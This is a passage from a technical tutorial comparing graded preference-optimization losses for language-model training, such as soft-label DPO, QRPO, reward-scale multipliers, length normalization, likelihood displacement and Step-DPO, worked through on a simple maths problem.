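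Furuta and colleagues also describe a conservative version of identity preference optimization that uses soft labels. Its resting point is h = p − 0.5, which is 0.099 for A over B and 0.168 for A over C. These values are in the right order, but each is only about a quarter of ΔU. A resting point can therefore depend on the score without equaling the score gap.

### The losses compared on two pairs

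The next table shows the push on each pair at the start of training, where h = 0, and at h = 2, after the model has learned to separate the solutions clearly.

| Loss | A over B, h = 0 | A over C, h = 0 | A over B, h = 2 | A over C, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Offset | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.168 | 0.214 |
| Weighted by ΔU | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.099 | 0.168 | 0.079 | 0.114 |
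| Soft label | 0.099 | 0.168 | −0.282 | −0.213 |
| Squared error | 0.8 | 1.4 | −3.2 | −2.6 |

Optimizers such as Adam, which most language-model training uses, largely cancel an overall rescaling of the loss, so the ratio between the two pairs is more informative than the absolute sizes. At the start, the offset loss pushes A over C only 12% harder than A over B, while the other graded losses push it 70% to 75% harder. The offset loss is therefore still close to binary DPO when it uses scores between 0 and 1 without rescaling.

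At h = 2, the last two losses have negative pushes, while the others are still widening the gap. For gaps this small, the soft-label loss and the squared error are nearly equivalent, because the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4 near zero. The squared error is then about eight times the soft-label loss, plus a constant. The two losses differ when a pair is far from its target. At h = 5, the push on A over B is −0.39 with a soft label and −9.2 with the squared error. A soft label's push never exceeds 1 in size, but under the squared error a few badly misjudged pairs can dominate a batch.

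Grading also limits the damage from pairs that judge noise has reversed. Suppose the judge scores the worse of two solutions 0.05 higher than the better one. Binary DPO then pushes toward the worse solution as hard as it pushes toward A over C. The offset loss pushes toward the worse solution with a strength of 0.512, which is 77% of its push toward A over C. For the other four losses, the wrong push is only about 7% of the push toward A over C. This is a practical reason to use the score in the loss, even for a developer who doesn't care how wrong a wrong answer is.

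The protection also reduces the influence of correctly ordered pairs with small gaps. CU-DPO chooses to include many such pairs in its second phase, and a loss that depends on ΔU in this way would largely undo that choice.

### CU-DPO's lemma

Mohsin and colleagues state as a lemma that h equals ΔU at the minimum of the DPO loss. They conclude from this that CU-DPO reaches the ideal model given above, with probabilities proportional to π_ref · exp(U/β). The table of losses shows that this can't be right for the loss they write down, which is binary DPO.

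In their proof, they correctly derive the slope of −log σ(h) as σ(h) − 1, which is not zero at any finite h. At h = 0.4, where the lemma puts the minimum for A over B, the slope is −0.401, so training would continue to widen the gap. For A over C at h = 0.7, it is −0.332. They never set the slope to zero. Instead, they assert that the model's predicted win probabilities must match the true ones at the minimum, and they take the true ones to be σ(ΔU).

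That step would be valid if the labels split like the votes in section two, with 59.9% marking A as chosen over B, or if the loss used a soft label of 0.599. The lemma holds in either case, and with the soft label the developer avoids training on pairs where 26 minutes is chosen over 24. But CU-DPO always marks the higher-scoring solution as chosen, and its loss has no soft label.

The paper's overview figure describes the last step as "utility-weighted DPO training", which leaves some doubt about whether the scores weight the loss. But the published loss has no weight, and adding one would not make the lemma hold, because a weighted binary loss has no finite minimum either. As the loss is written, the scores affect training only by determining which solutions the model repairs, which pairs enter training, and which solution in each pair is the chosen one. Any gain over ordinary DPO would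 then be evidence that choosing pairs well helps, but little evidence about graded losses.

In an empirical check, Mohsin and colleagues found that the implicit reward after training was very close to linear in the score (R² = 0.97). This doesn't confirm the lemma, which also requires a slope of 1. The fit would be just as good if every reward gap were five times the corresponding score gap.

Hard labels can also produce graded rewards through features that solutions to different problems share, such as working step by step or checking the result. If a feature belongs to the chosen solution in 70% of its pairs, a model that relied on this feature alone would settle at h = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Features typical of high-scoring solutions would belong to the chosen solution more often and receive larger rewards, so reward would rise with score even though no label contained a score. This is only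 a possible explanation, and the paper's data don't test it.

A developer can check a trained model more directly by plotting h against ΔU for held-out pairs at several training checkpoints. If the lemma applied, the points would approach a line through the origin with slope 1 and stay there. With hard labels, the line would probably keep getting steeper as long as training continued.

### Training on single solutions

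All of these losses need two solutions to the same problem, because comparing them cancels β log Z(x), a term that depends only on the prompt. Training on a single solution requires the value of that term, since the target for the implicit reward is then U − β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of exp(U/β) over everything the reference model might write.

Estimating this average from samples can be hopeless, since a few rare answers with very high rewards may dominate it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Their method, QRPO, avoids the problem by changing the reward. It replaces a solution's score with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's own solutions that score no higher. If scores vary continuously, the quantiles of the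 reference model's solutions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every problem, whatever the scores look like. The average then has an exact value,

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1),

and the loss for one solution is

loss = (q − β log Z − r)²,

where r is the solution's implicit reward. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the resting point is r = q − 0.77. The table applies this to the tank problem with invented quantiles.

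| Solution | Quantile q | Target for r | Target change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.18 | +1.8 |
| B | 0.60 | −0.17 | −1.7 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.52 | −5.2 |

QRPO gives each solution its own target. A loss on pairs can reach its minimum while both solutions become less probable, but QRPO's target for solution A is above A's starting probability. Matrenok and colleagues add that both solutions in a pair can be better than what the model usually writes. A loss on pairs still lowers the probability of one, while QRPO can raise both.

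The quantile is a flawed measure of quality because it records a solution's rank among the reference model's solutions. B would have the same target with a score of 0.5 or 0.85 if the same share of solutions scored below it. Matrenok and colleagues show that a developer can transform the quantile further and still calculate Z exactly, but the input is still a rank.

Only solutions above the 77th percentile become more likely at β = 0.1. Suppose the model solves an easy problem nine times in ten, and the judge ranks the correct solutions by clarity. A correct solution in the middle of the ranking would have a target change of −2.7, which makes it 15 times less likely. This reduction is reasonable only if the judge's finer distinctions are real rather than noise.

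QRPO also needs a sample of scored solutions from the reference model for every problem, and Matrenok and colleagues found that larger samples improved results. With eight solutions, the quantile moves in steps of 0.125, or 1.25 in log-probability at β = 0.1. CU-DPO's eight solutions per problem would not quite work, because each came from a different prompt and so they aren't an ordinary sample of the model's output. An answer key gives only two scores, so the quantiles are no longer evenly spread, and the QRPO paper derives a separate formula for such cases. It treats the share of tests that a program passes as continuous. In its programming experiment, QRPO passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

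The estimate of 10⁴⁰ samples doesn't apply to a score like U, which can't exceed 1. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a hundred samples would give β log Z to within about 0.02, and a developer could use the scores directly as rewards. The estimate is less reliable for hard problems, where good solutions are rare. Suppose 1% of solutions score 0.9 and the rest score 0.2. A sample of eight would contain no good solution 92% of the time, and the targets for that problem would then be about 0.25 too high. Quantiles are less sensitive to such samples, because missing the few best solutions barely changes the rank of the others.

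### Fitting the labels and writing good answers

A model can match every soft label exactly and still write the wrong answer, because the reward gap measures how far the model has moved from the reference, while the answer depends on the model's final probabilities. With the reference log-probabilities of −40 for A and −38 for B, and β now 0.5, a reward gap of 0.4 shifts the difference by only 0.8. The soft-label loss is at its minimum, and the positive gap means the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. Yet B is still 3.3 times as likely as A, so a model that always gave the more probable of the two would answer 26 minutes. Binary DPO would keep increasing the gap past h = 1, where A becomes more likely than B.

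Furuta and colleagues call this an objective mismatch and illustrate it with a small simulation. The model chooses among 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from first to last, and its training data cluster around the 20th and 70th actions. They draw preference labels from the Bradley–Terry model, fit a reward with each loss and calculate the resulting policy. The soft-label loss reproduces the preferences accurately, but the most probable action under its policy remains in the low-reward region. Binary DPO and geometric averaging both move probability to high-reward actions.

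Furuta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model trained to write plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. They tested how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked the better of two plans higher. Binary DPO scored 94.0% on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% when one plan came from GPT-4 and 66.3% when it came from GPT-3.5. The soft-label loss had the best average accuracy. But when PaLM 2-L compared the trained models' own plans with GPT-4's, the soft-label model won only 36% of the time, against 66% for binary DPO and 72% for geometric averaging.

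The result is a good reason not to judge a graded loss by how well it fits held-out preferences, but it is weaker evidence against soft labels themselves. At its minimum, the soft-label loss gives the best trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model for the chosen β and reward scale. If the most probable answer is still poor, the penalty for moving away from the reference model may be too strong. In the tank problem, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 makes A the more probable answer with the same soft label. Furuta and colleagues compare β values on the planning task only for binary DPO and geometric averaging, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the soft-label model's deficit a smaller β would remove.

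Two features of the experiment also limit what it implies for mathematics. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, which makes the mismatch as visible as possible. If the tank model sampled between A and B in proportion to their probabilities, soft-label training at β = 0.5 would raise A's share from 12% to 23%, an improvement that greedy decoding hides. The tasks were also open-ended, and Furuta and colleagues argue that such tasks benefit from lowering the probability of both answers in a pair so that the model explores new ones. They note that a fall in the preferred answer's probability matters more in mathematics and programming.

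A developer who chooses a loss with a resting point can check for the mismatch before training. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected solution by d, the target reward gap must exceed βd for the chosen solution to become more likely than the rejected one. When A is preferred to B, d is 2 and the target is 0.4, so β must be below 0.2.

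## Setting how large the required gap should be

The losses in the last section treat one unit of score as one unit of reward, but that rate is arbitrary. Grading the same solutions from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 would make every gap a hundred times larger. Unscaled scores from 0 to 1 also give weak targets. Even when a perfect solution is paired with a worthless one, the target probability that the perfect one wins is only σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

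A developer therefore needs a multiplier k, the number of reward units per unit of score. The target for a pair is then kΔU. The table shows how three values of k affect the soft-label loss on the tank problem.

| Multiplier k | Label, A over B | Label, A over C | Extra push on A over C at the start | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 70% | 0.654 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 24% | 0.249 |
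| 20 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | under 0.1% | 0.002 |

Setting the multiplier k to 5 gives labels closer to the verdicts of a competent marker. It also makes the loss treat the two pairs more alike, because the logistic function flattens out, and at k = 20 the loss is practically binary DPO. With the offset loss, raising k from 1 to 5 instead widens the difference between the pairs. At h = 2, the push for A over C goes from 27% to 64% stronger than the push for A over B. Under the squared error, the push for A over C is 75% stronger at the start of training for any k.

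### From reward to probability

The multiplier k sets the target h = kΔU in units of reward. A model that reaches it has shifted the difference in log-probability between the two solutions by kΔU/β relative to the reference model. With k = 1 and β = 0.1, that shift is 4 for A over B and 7 for A over C, which multiplies the odds of A against B by e⁴ ≈ 55 and the odds of A against C by about 1,100. A target that corresponds to a modest win probability can therefore require a large change in the model.

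With k = 5 and the same β, the odds of A against B would have to rise about 500 million-fold. Raising β to 0.5 brings the factors back to 55 and 1,100, because the resting point depends only on k/β. Under the soft-label loss, k = 5 with β = 0.5 leads to the same final model as k = 1 with β = 0.1, but training starts with the more equal pushes in the table's second row.

### Fitting the multiplier to choices

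Observed choices offer one way to set k. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the Bradley–Terry model with an explicit noise scale, so that the better answer wins with probability σ(reward gap / noise scale). If the score stands in for the reward, k is one divided by the noise scale. A developer can then show people pairs with known score gaps, record their choices, and find the k that makes those choices most likely under σ(kΔU). This is a logistic regression without a constant term. If every pair has the same gap and people choose the better solution with frequency p,

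k = log[p/(1 − p)] / ΔU.

A frequency of 88% at a gap of 0.4 gives k = 5. All pairs share this multiplier, so their votes can be pooled, and 400 votes at that gap would give k with a standard error of about 0.4. This takes far fewer votes than measuring each pair's win rate separately. Errors in the judge's scores lower the estimate. If true gaps are typically around 0.2 and the scores are as noisy as those of CU-DPO's judge, a true multiplier of 5 would be estimated as roughly 3.6.

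The method fails on unanimous pairs such as A over B, since p = 1 gives an infinite k. A developer would have to fit k on pairs that people dispute, such as two correct solutions that differ in clarity, and hope that the same k holds for errors. Even ordinary assistant data can be too one-sided. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. They held out one annotator at a time and kept the cases in which the others agreed on which response was better. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 96% of the time when their average strength was at most 1.5, and every time when it was higher, so only the weakest preferences contain any information about k.

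For mathematics, it is more practical to tune k on held-out problems. For losses with a resting point, the check at the end of the last section shows that k must exceed βd/ΔU, where d is how much higher the reference model's log-probability is for the rejected solution than for the chosen one. For A over B at β = 0.5, k must be above 2.5.

Tuning can also make graded labels nearly binary. Khorasani and colleagues tried four multipliers for Kim and colleagues' soft-label method on HelpSteer3, and the largest, 2.2 per point of preference strength, worked best. It gives labels of 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three strengths. For one of their own losses, they tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 reward units per point on an older dataset. The trained models beat a DPO model on 54%, 60% and 54% of 224 prompts, respectively. Each percentage has a margin of error of more than six points, so 1 may have done best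 by chance.

### β and the size of each step

In the usual account, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov shows that β also multiplies the gradient, so at a fixed learning rate a smaller β means smaller steps. Write D for the shift in log-probability difference, so that h = βD. The DPO loss pushes D with strength βσ(−βD). If training effectively stops once this push falls below some tolerance t, it stops at

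D = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1).

For β up to 2t, the model stays at its starting point. It moves farthest near β = 4.6t and less far at larger values. Kruzhilov tested this prediction by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference, peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and was 0.54 at β = 0.01. Below β = 0.002, it fell towards zero.

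Under the same stopping rule, a small multiplier k widens the dead zone. A soft label's initial push is β(p − 0.5), so the pair A over B does not move until β exceeds about 10t with k = 1, or 2.6t with k = 5.

Most developers will never see this effect because they use AdamW, which cancels β as it cancels any other rescaling of the loss. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation holds for β in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 and fails only at around 0.00001 or below.

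### Reading the training curves

With a small multiplier, a flat loss curve can mean success. The soft-label loss starts at log 2 = 0.693, and at k = 1 it can't fall below 0.654 on the two tank pairs. The average reward gap is more informative:

- If it levels off near kΔU while the wrong solutions are still the more probable ones, the multiplier is too small for that β.
- If it stays near zero, the steps are too small.
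- If it is still climbing when training ends, well short of kΔU, and pairs with large and small score gaps have similar reward gaps, the multiplier is too large. The KL divergence usually keeps growing too.

Under the squared error, a multiplier that is too large also causes pairs with large score gaps to dominate the average loss. At k = 5, the starting loss is 4 for A over B and 12.25 for A over C.

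Loss values are unreliable for comparing runs with different settings. The lowest possible loss depends on k, and the DPO loss depends on β and D only through their product. Kruzhilov trained one model with β = 0.01 and another with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one model had about three times the KL divergence from the reference. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, differed by about 14 points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed about tenfold in KL divergence.

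The proposed remedy is to subtract log 2 from the loss and divide the result by β. This leaves the best model unchanged, removes β from the step size and makes the curves comparable. In eight paired runs with matched learning rates, test scores did not differ significantly, as expected from a change of units.

Reward gaps also grow during training, so a fixed threshold on them gradually changes meaning. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses the gaps to detect mislabelled pairs, and divides each gap by a robust measure of the gaps' current spread. β cancels in that ratio too.

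### Margins set by the model's own gaps

Some methods don't use a score, so they have no need to convert one into a reward. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which sets each pair's offset from the model's current reward gap. At every step, γ-PO divides a fixed total margin among the pairs in the batch and a sample of recent pairs. Pairs that the model already separates clearly get slightly more margin, because extra margin adds less to their loss, and doubtful pairs get slightly less. A penalty on uneven shares keeps all the margins near a base value. The reasoning is that a pair with a small reward gap is more likely to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

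They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 models. Average scores were 1.1 to 6.2 points higher than with DPO and 2.1 to 5.8 points higher than with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and averages log-probability over tokens. There is weaker evidence that the gain comes from protection against bad labels. If the method mainly protected against wrong labels, its advantage should have grown as more labels were flipped, but on Mistral 7B its advantage over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of them flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped.

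On checkable problems, a small reward gap instead means that the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish the two answers. If the model currently ranks C above A, the pair gets a reduced margin, even though its label is certain and its score gap is the largest in the example.

### A scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues keep an outside measure of strength and add a scale q for each prompt, because people disagree more about some prompts than others. They put q in two different places:

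advantage-only loss = −log σ(h/q − kΔU)

whole-residual loss = −log σ((h − kΔU)/q)

With k = 5, A's reward must normally exceed B's by more than 2. Setting q = 2 in the advantage-only loss raises this threshold to 4. In the whole-residual loss, the threshold stays at 2 and the larger q only makes the loss less sensitive, halving the push at a gap of 2 from 0.5 to 0.25. The experiments replaced ΔU with HelpSteer3's preference strengths, which range from 1 to 3, and counted each point as one unit of reward.

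Most prompts in the data have only one pair, which is not enough to estimate a scale. Khorasani and colleagues therefore split the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot models, each without one group. They measured each pair's reward gap with the pilot that had not seen its prompt. They then trained a small network to predict the scale q from features of the prompt, keeping q between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1. Prompts on which the pilots fell short of the required gap tended to get a larger q. Finally, they froze the network and used its scales to train the final model.

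This q does not measure how noisy a prompt's labels are. Khorasani and colleagues prove that comparisons on one prompt can determine its scale only if the margins are inconsistent with every way of assigning one number to each answer. Only 12 of HelpSteer3's 22,756 prompts meet that condition. Margins calculated from scores never meet it, because the scores already assign one number to each answer. Doubling both q and each reward's distance from kU always leaves the loss unchanged.

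The table shows how often each trained Llama model beat a DPO model on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a separate reward model as the judge.

| Loss | 1B (%) | 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offset by strength, no prompt scale | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| Advantage-only | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| Whole-residual | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Whole-residual, length-normalized, q = 1 | not reported | 56.6 |
| Whole-residual, length-normalized, learned q | 61.5 | 65.3 |

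For the 8B model, neither the prompt scale nor length normalization did much alone, but together they added about ten points. On AlpacaEval with a different judge, the combined method beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers in 21.6% of comparisons after correction for length, versus 17.8% with q = 1 and 16.4% for DPO.

These are single training runs, and another result in the same paper suggests how much such runs vary. Khorasani and colleagues also retested γ-PO with a base margin of 0.02 and a penalty so strong that the offsets changed by less than 0.0001, which makes the loss practically the same as DPO's. Yet the 1B model trained with it beat the DPO model on 54.6% of these 800 prompts and on 47.3% of another 400. Differences of four or five points in the table therefore mean little. The gain of nearly nine points from learning q at 8B is harder to dismiss, but it required training five extra models.

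Rescaling by prompt is a poor fit for anyone who wants larger errors to count more. Suppose three correct solutions to another problem score 0.95, 0.91 and 0.88, differing only in tidiness. If a developer divides each problem's scores by their range, the gaps on both problems become 0.57, 0.43 and 1. Preferring the tidiest solution to the least tidy then counts as much as preferring A to C, and judge noise on the second problem grows by a factor of 14. Rescaling therefore removes the comparison across prompts that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem requires. It is easier to defend when the judge uses a narrow band of scores on some prompts for no good reason.

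The losses with a learned q do this only partly. With q between 0.5 and 2, the advantage-only loss can require up to four times as large a reward gap on one prompt as on another for the same difference in score. The whole-residual loss keeps the required gap the same across prompts, but it gives prompts with a large q less weight near that gap, so training tends to fit them less well when it has to trade one prompt against another.

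### Answer length as a false scale

A solution's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long solutions produce large reward gaps more easily. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the chosen solution by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in the rejected one by the same amount. At β = 0.1, the reward gap is 0.2 if both solutions have 50 tokens and 2 if both have 500. If the required gap is 2, the long pair meets it and the short pair reaches only a tenth of it, even though the model has changed equally per token.

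A difference in length can create a reward gap even when the model has learned nothing about which solution is better. If the log-probability of every token in both solutions falls by 0.01, a chosen solution of 100 tokens loses 1 and a rejected one of 500 tokens loses 5. With β = 0.1, the difference of 4 becomes a reward gap of 0.4, which equals the raw target for A over B.

Length can distort a learned prompt scale in the same way. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margins, average length and per-token reward gaps that differ only in how much their answer lengths vary. Fitting q to summed log-probabilities gives the prompt with more variable lengths a larger scale, while fitting it to per-token averages gives both a scale of 1.

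Their length-normalized loss uses such averages and, like the one in *Apertus 1.5*, needs a larger β. They multiplied the original β of 0.05 by the median answer length in HelpSteer3, 364.5 tokens, to get 18.2. When answer lengths vary, this scaling does not reproduce the original penalty for diverging from the reference model.

Length normalization can overcorrect when a wrong solution is nearly correct. If a long solution goes wrong in one number, the few tokens that differ from the correct solution must produce the whole reward gap. Dividing by 500 tokens instead of 50 means their log-probabilities must change ten times as much to reach the same target.

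## Training on a rejected solution that is almost right

Scores, weights and offsets change how strongly training pushes two solutions apart, but not which words the push affects. B's score of 0.5 indicates that the error is small, but not that it is a single number on the second line or that everything before it is correct.

### A and B token by token

A solution's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the contrast between A and B splits into one term per token. Suppose A and B both end with the word "minutes" and each number is one token.

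| Text in A | Text in B | Effect of training on A over B |
|---|---|---|
| 12 − 2 = 10 | 12 − 2 = 10 | None, because the gradients cancel |
| 240/10 = | 240/10 = | None, because the gradients cancel |
| 24 | 26 | Favours 24 over 26 |
| minutes | minutes | Favours the word after 24 over the same word after 26 |

The shared opening adds the same terms to both log-probabilities, so it cancels out of the reward gap and contributes nothing to the gradient. DPO therefore contrasts the two solutions only from the wrong number onward. In section one's example, the reference model was 7.4 times as likely to write B as A, and nearly all of that preference must come from the choice between 26 and 24.

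Most near misses don't match A's wording this closely. In a separate attempt, the model might write, "Each minute 12 litres flow in and 2 leak out, so the level rises by 10. Dividing 240 by 10 gives 26 minutes." This attempt makes the same slip, but its wording differs from A's from the first word, so nothing cancels exactly. DPO gives every token of the rejected solution the same weight, βσ(−h), and therefore pushes down the probability of the correct step "the level rises by 10" along with that of the wrong answer, 26.

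Some of this damage averages out over many pairs. Suppose the model subtracts the leak in half of its attempts, and reaches the right answer in 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Then 89% of right solutions subtract the leak, compared with 18% of wrong ones, so training on right-over-wrong pairs favours subtraction overall. If the model already subtracts the leak in 95% of attempts, with the same success rates, the shares are 99% and 81%, and training pushes the sound step down almost as often as it pushes it up.

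A smaller target weakens the push against the whole rejected solution and doesn't single out the error. With a soft label based on the unscaled score gap, the starting push on A over B is 0.099, compared with 0.5 for a binary label. Training therefore pushes down both the sound steps and the wrong number in B about a fifth as hard.

### How the chosen solution loses probability

As section one showed, training on A over B can make A itself less probable. The word "minutes" shows one way this happens. Suppose the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after 24 and 0.8 after 26. Let s be the similarity of the model's internal states in those two contexts, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If training changes only the output layer, and the states are equally large, the logit of "minutes" after 24 (its score before conversion to a probability) changes in proportion to

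(1 − 0.9) − (1 − 0.8)s.

This is negative whenever s is above 0.5. The contexts differ by only one number, so s is probably close to 1. The word would then become less likely in the correct solution too. The effect on one word is small, but an early mistake in a long solution is followed by many such words.

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, analysed pairs that differ in only a few tokens. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, summarize the result, DPO raises the probability of the tokens that differ but lowers that of later ones. The Smaug paper's corrected loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty when the chosen answer falls below its starting probability:

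loss = −log σ(h − βλ · max(0, log π_ref(chosen) − log π(chosen))),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In section one's example, the DPO loss was 0.31 whether A's log-probability rose from −40 to −37 or fell to −42. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, DPOP leaves the first loss at 0.31 but raises the second to 0.69, because A has lost 2 units of log-probability.

DPOP has helped only a little on reasoning tasks. Li and colleagues compared it with DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics, programming and database problems. For Llama 3 8B, it raised accuracy from 82.6% to 83.2% on GSM8K and from 43.5% to 43.9% on MATH, but lowered it from 38.4% to 36.6% on HumanEval. Their own method finds tokens where the model's top two choices are close and reduces the influence of the next five tokens. After one round, it averaged 56.1% over six tests, against 53.9% for DPO, but most of that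 gain came from HumanEval, and on MATH it did no better than DPOP.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the general problem "likelihood displacement", in which the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the training loss. They consider it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

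Later tokens can't be the only cause of displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability during training. "Unintentional Unalignment" reports that it also happened with single-token answers, when models were trained to answer a prompt with one word and to prefer that word over another. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

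A simplified example shows how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Suppose the model represents "Yes" as 1, "No" as −1 and "Never" as −2, and a word's logit is its number times the model's internal state. Favouring "No" over "Never" moves the state by −1 − (−2) = +1. This lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap between them widens as intended. But it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and numbers such as 24 and 26 may not behave like these words.

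For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. It adds up the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, giving a vector a for the chosen answer and b for the rejected one, and calculates

CHES = a·b − a·a.

They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the loss, although Pal and colleagues had proposed it as a warning sign.

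The formula may explain why the two measures disagree. CHES would be zero for identical answers, as it should be, because their gradients would cancel. The score is highest when the answers have similar states and the rejected one is longer, since b is then larger than a. By this measure, B is safer to pair with A than a near miss that takes twice as many words to reach 26. Razin and colleagues did not test this on mathematics.

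In their most serious example, they trained Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, and both answers were refusals in over 70% of the preference pairs. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more than adding this loss did. Pairs of two correct solutions that differ in clarity might carry a similar risk, since both contain reasoning the model should keep.

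### Newer evidence on displacement

The freed probability can go to text that appears in neither answer. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves this for a model that ignores word order. Trained on A over B, such a model could favour 24 only by making it more likely at every position, so it would move towards writing nothing but 24. Real language models use context, but *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) concludes that their probability can also move to other outputs, particularly ones that were likely before DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form, the squeezing effect, in which almost all the freed probability moves to the model's single most likely answer. It also reports that pushing the rejected answer down less strongly markedly reduces this effect. This supports using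 smaller targets for near misses, even though smaller targets don't locate the error.

How often each pair appears also affects the result. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers and a model with only one adjustable parameter, so that making the second-best answer more likely makes the best one less likely. Each answer starts with a probability of one third. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the two weaker answers, DPO reduced the best answer's probability to 0.21. With ten comparisons of each pair, it rose to 0.48. DPOP and identity preference optimization also ranked the best answer last in the unbalanced case. A large model has far more parameters to adjust, but related solutions still share most of them.

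Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the penalty that keeps the model near the reference. DPO's loss contains only the answers in the data, and they prove that it also follows from a flawed optimization problem in which the penalty covers only those answers. Each answer's penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. This penalty is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. In the best solutions to the flawed problem, every answer in the data falls to about 37% of its old probability or less, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward.

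The replacement, SquaredPO, uses the penalty (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. In practice it gives each answer its own β, which doubles when the answer's probability halves. In a test of both methods, Llama 3 8B was trained on summaries of Reddit posts for four epochs, or passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing it in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After one epoch, DPO's summaries beat the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons, and SquaredPO's did so in 50.8%. After four epochs, DPO's rate had fallen to 34.7%, while SquaredPO's was 51.0%. SquaredPO's benefit in this test was protection against training for too long, so a developer who stops after one epoch would gain little.

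Most of the gap between the two rewards can also come from the rejected answer becoming less likely, even without displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the average reward of DPO's chosen answers rose early in training, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers reached −25. Because +2 is still positive, the chosen answers ended up more likely than at the start. It is therefore useful to plot the two rewards separately, since the gap alone doesn't show how much each one changed. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that raising the chosen answer's probability further can leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

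### Training on the first wrong step

If a developer knows which step went wrong, the pair can start there. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, compare two versions of a single step that follow the same correct opening:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(good step | opening)/π_ref(good step | opening)] − β log[π(bad step | opening)/π_ref(bad step | opening)]).

The opening here includes the problem. It is part of the prompt, so training doesn't push it in either direction.

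To build the data, they had the model solve problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. People or GPT-4 then found the first error in each solution. Finally, the model continued several times from the last correct step to produce a good replacement. For B, the opening is 12 − 2 = 10, the rejected step is 240/10 = 26, and the chosen step is 240/10 = 24.

Ordinary DPO with A preferred over B already has almost the same loss, because the shared opening cancels. Step-DPO has the advantage of creating a shared opening for any near miss, however the model worded it, and dropping the text after the error. The comparison then excludes the word "minutes". The two steps are still very similar, so single-token displacement remains possible.

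Lai and colleagues used about 10,000 such pairs and fewer than 500 training steps to raise MATH accuracy by nearly 3 percentage points for models with over 70 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8% on MATH and 94.0% on GSM8K. They also found that replacement steps written by the model itself worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4.

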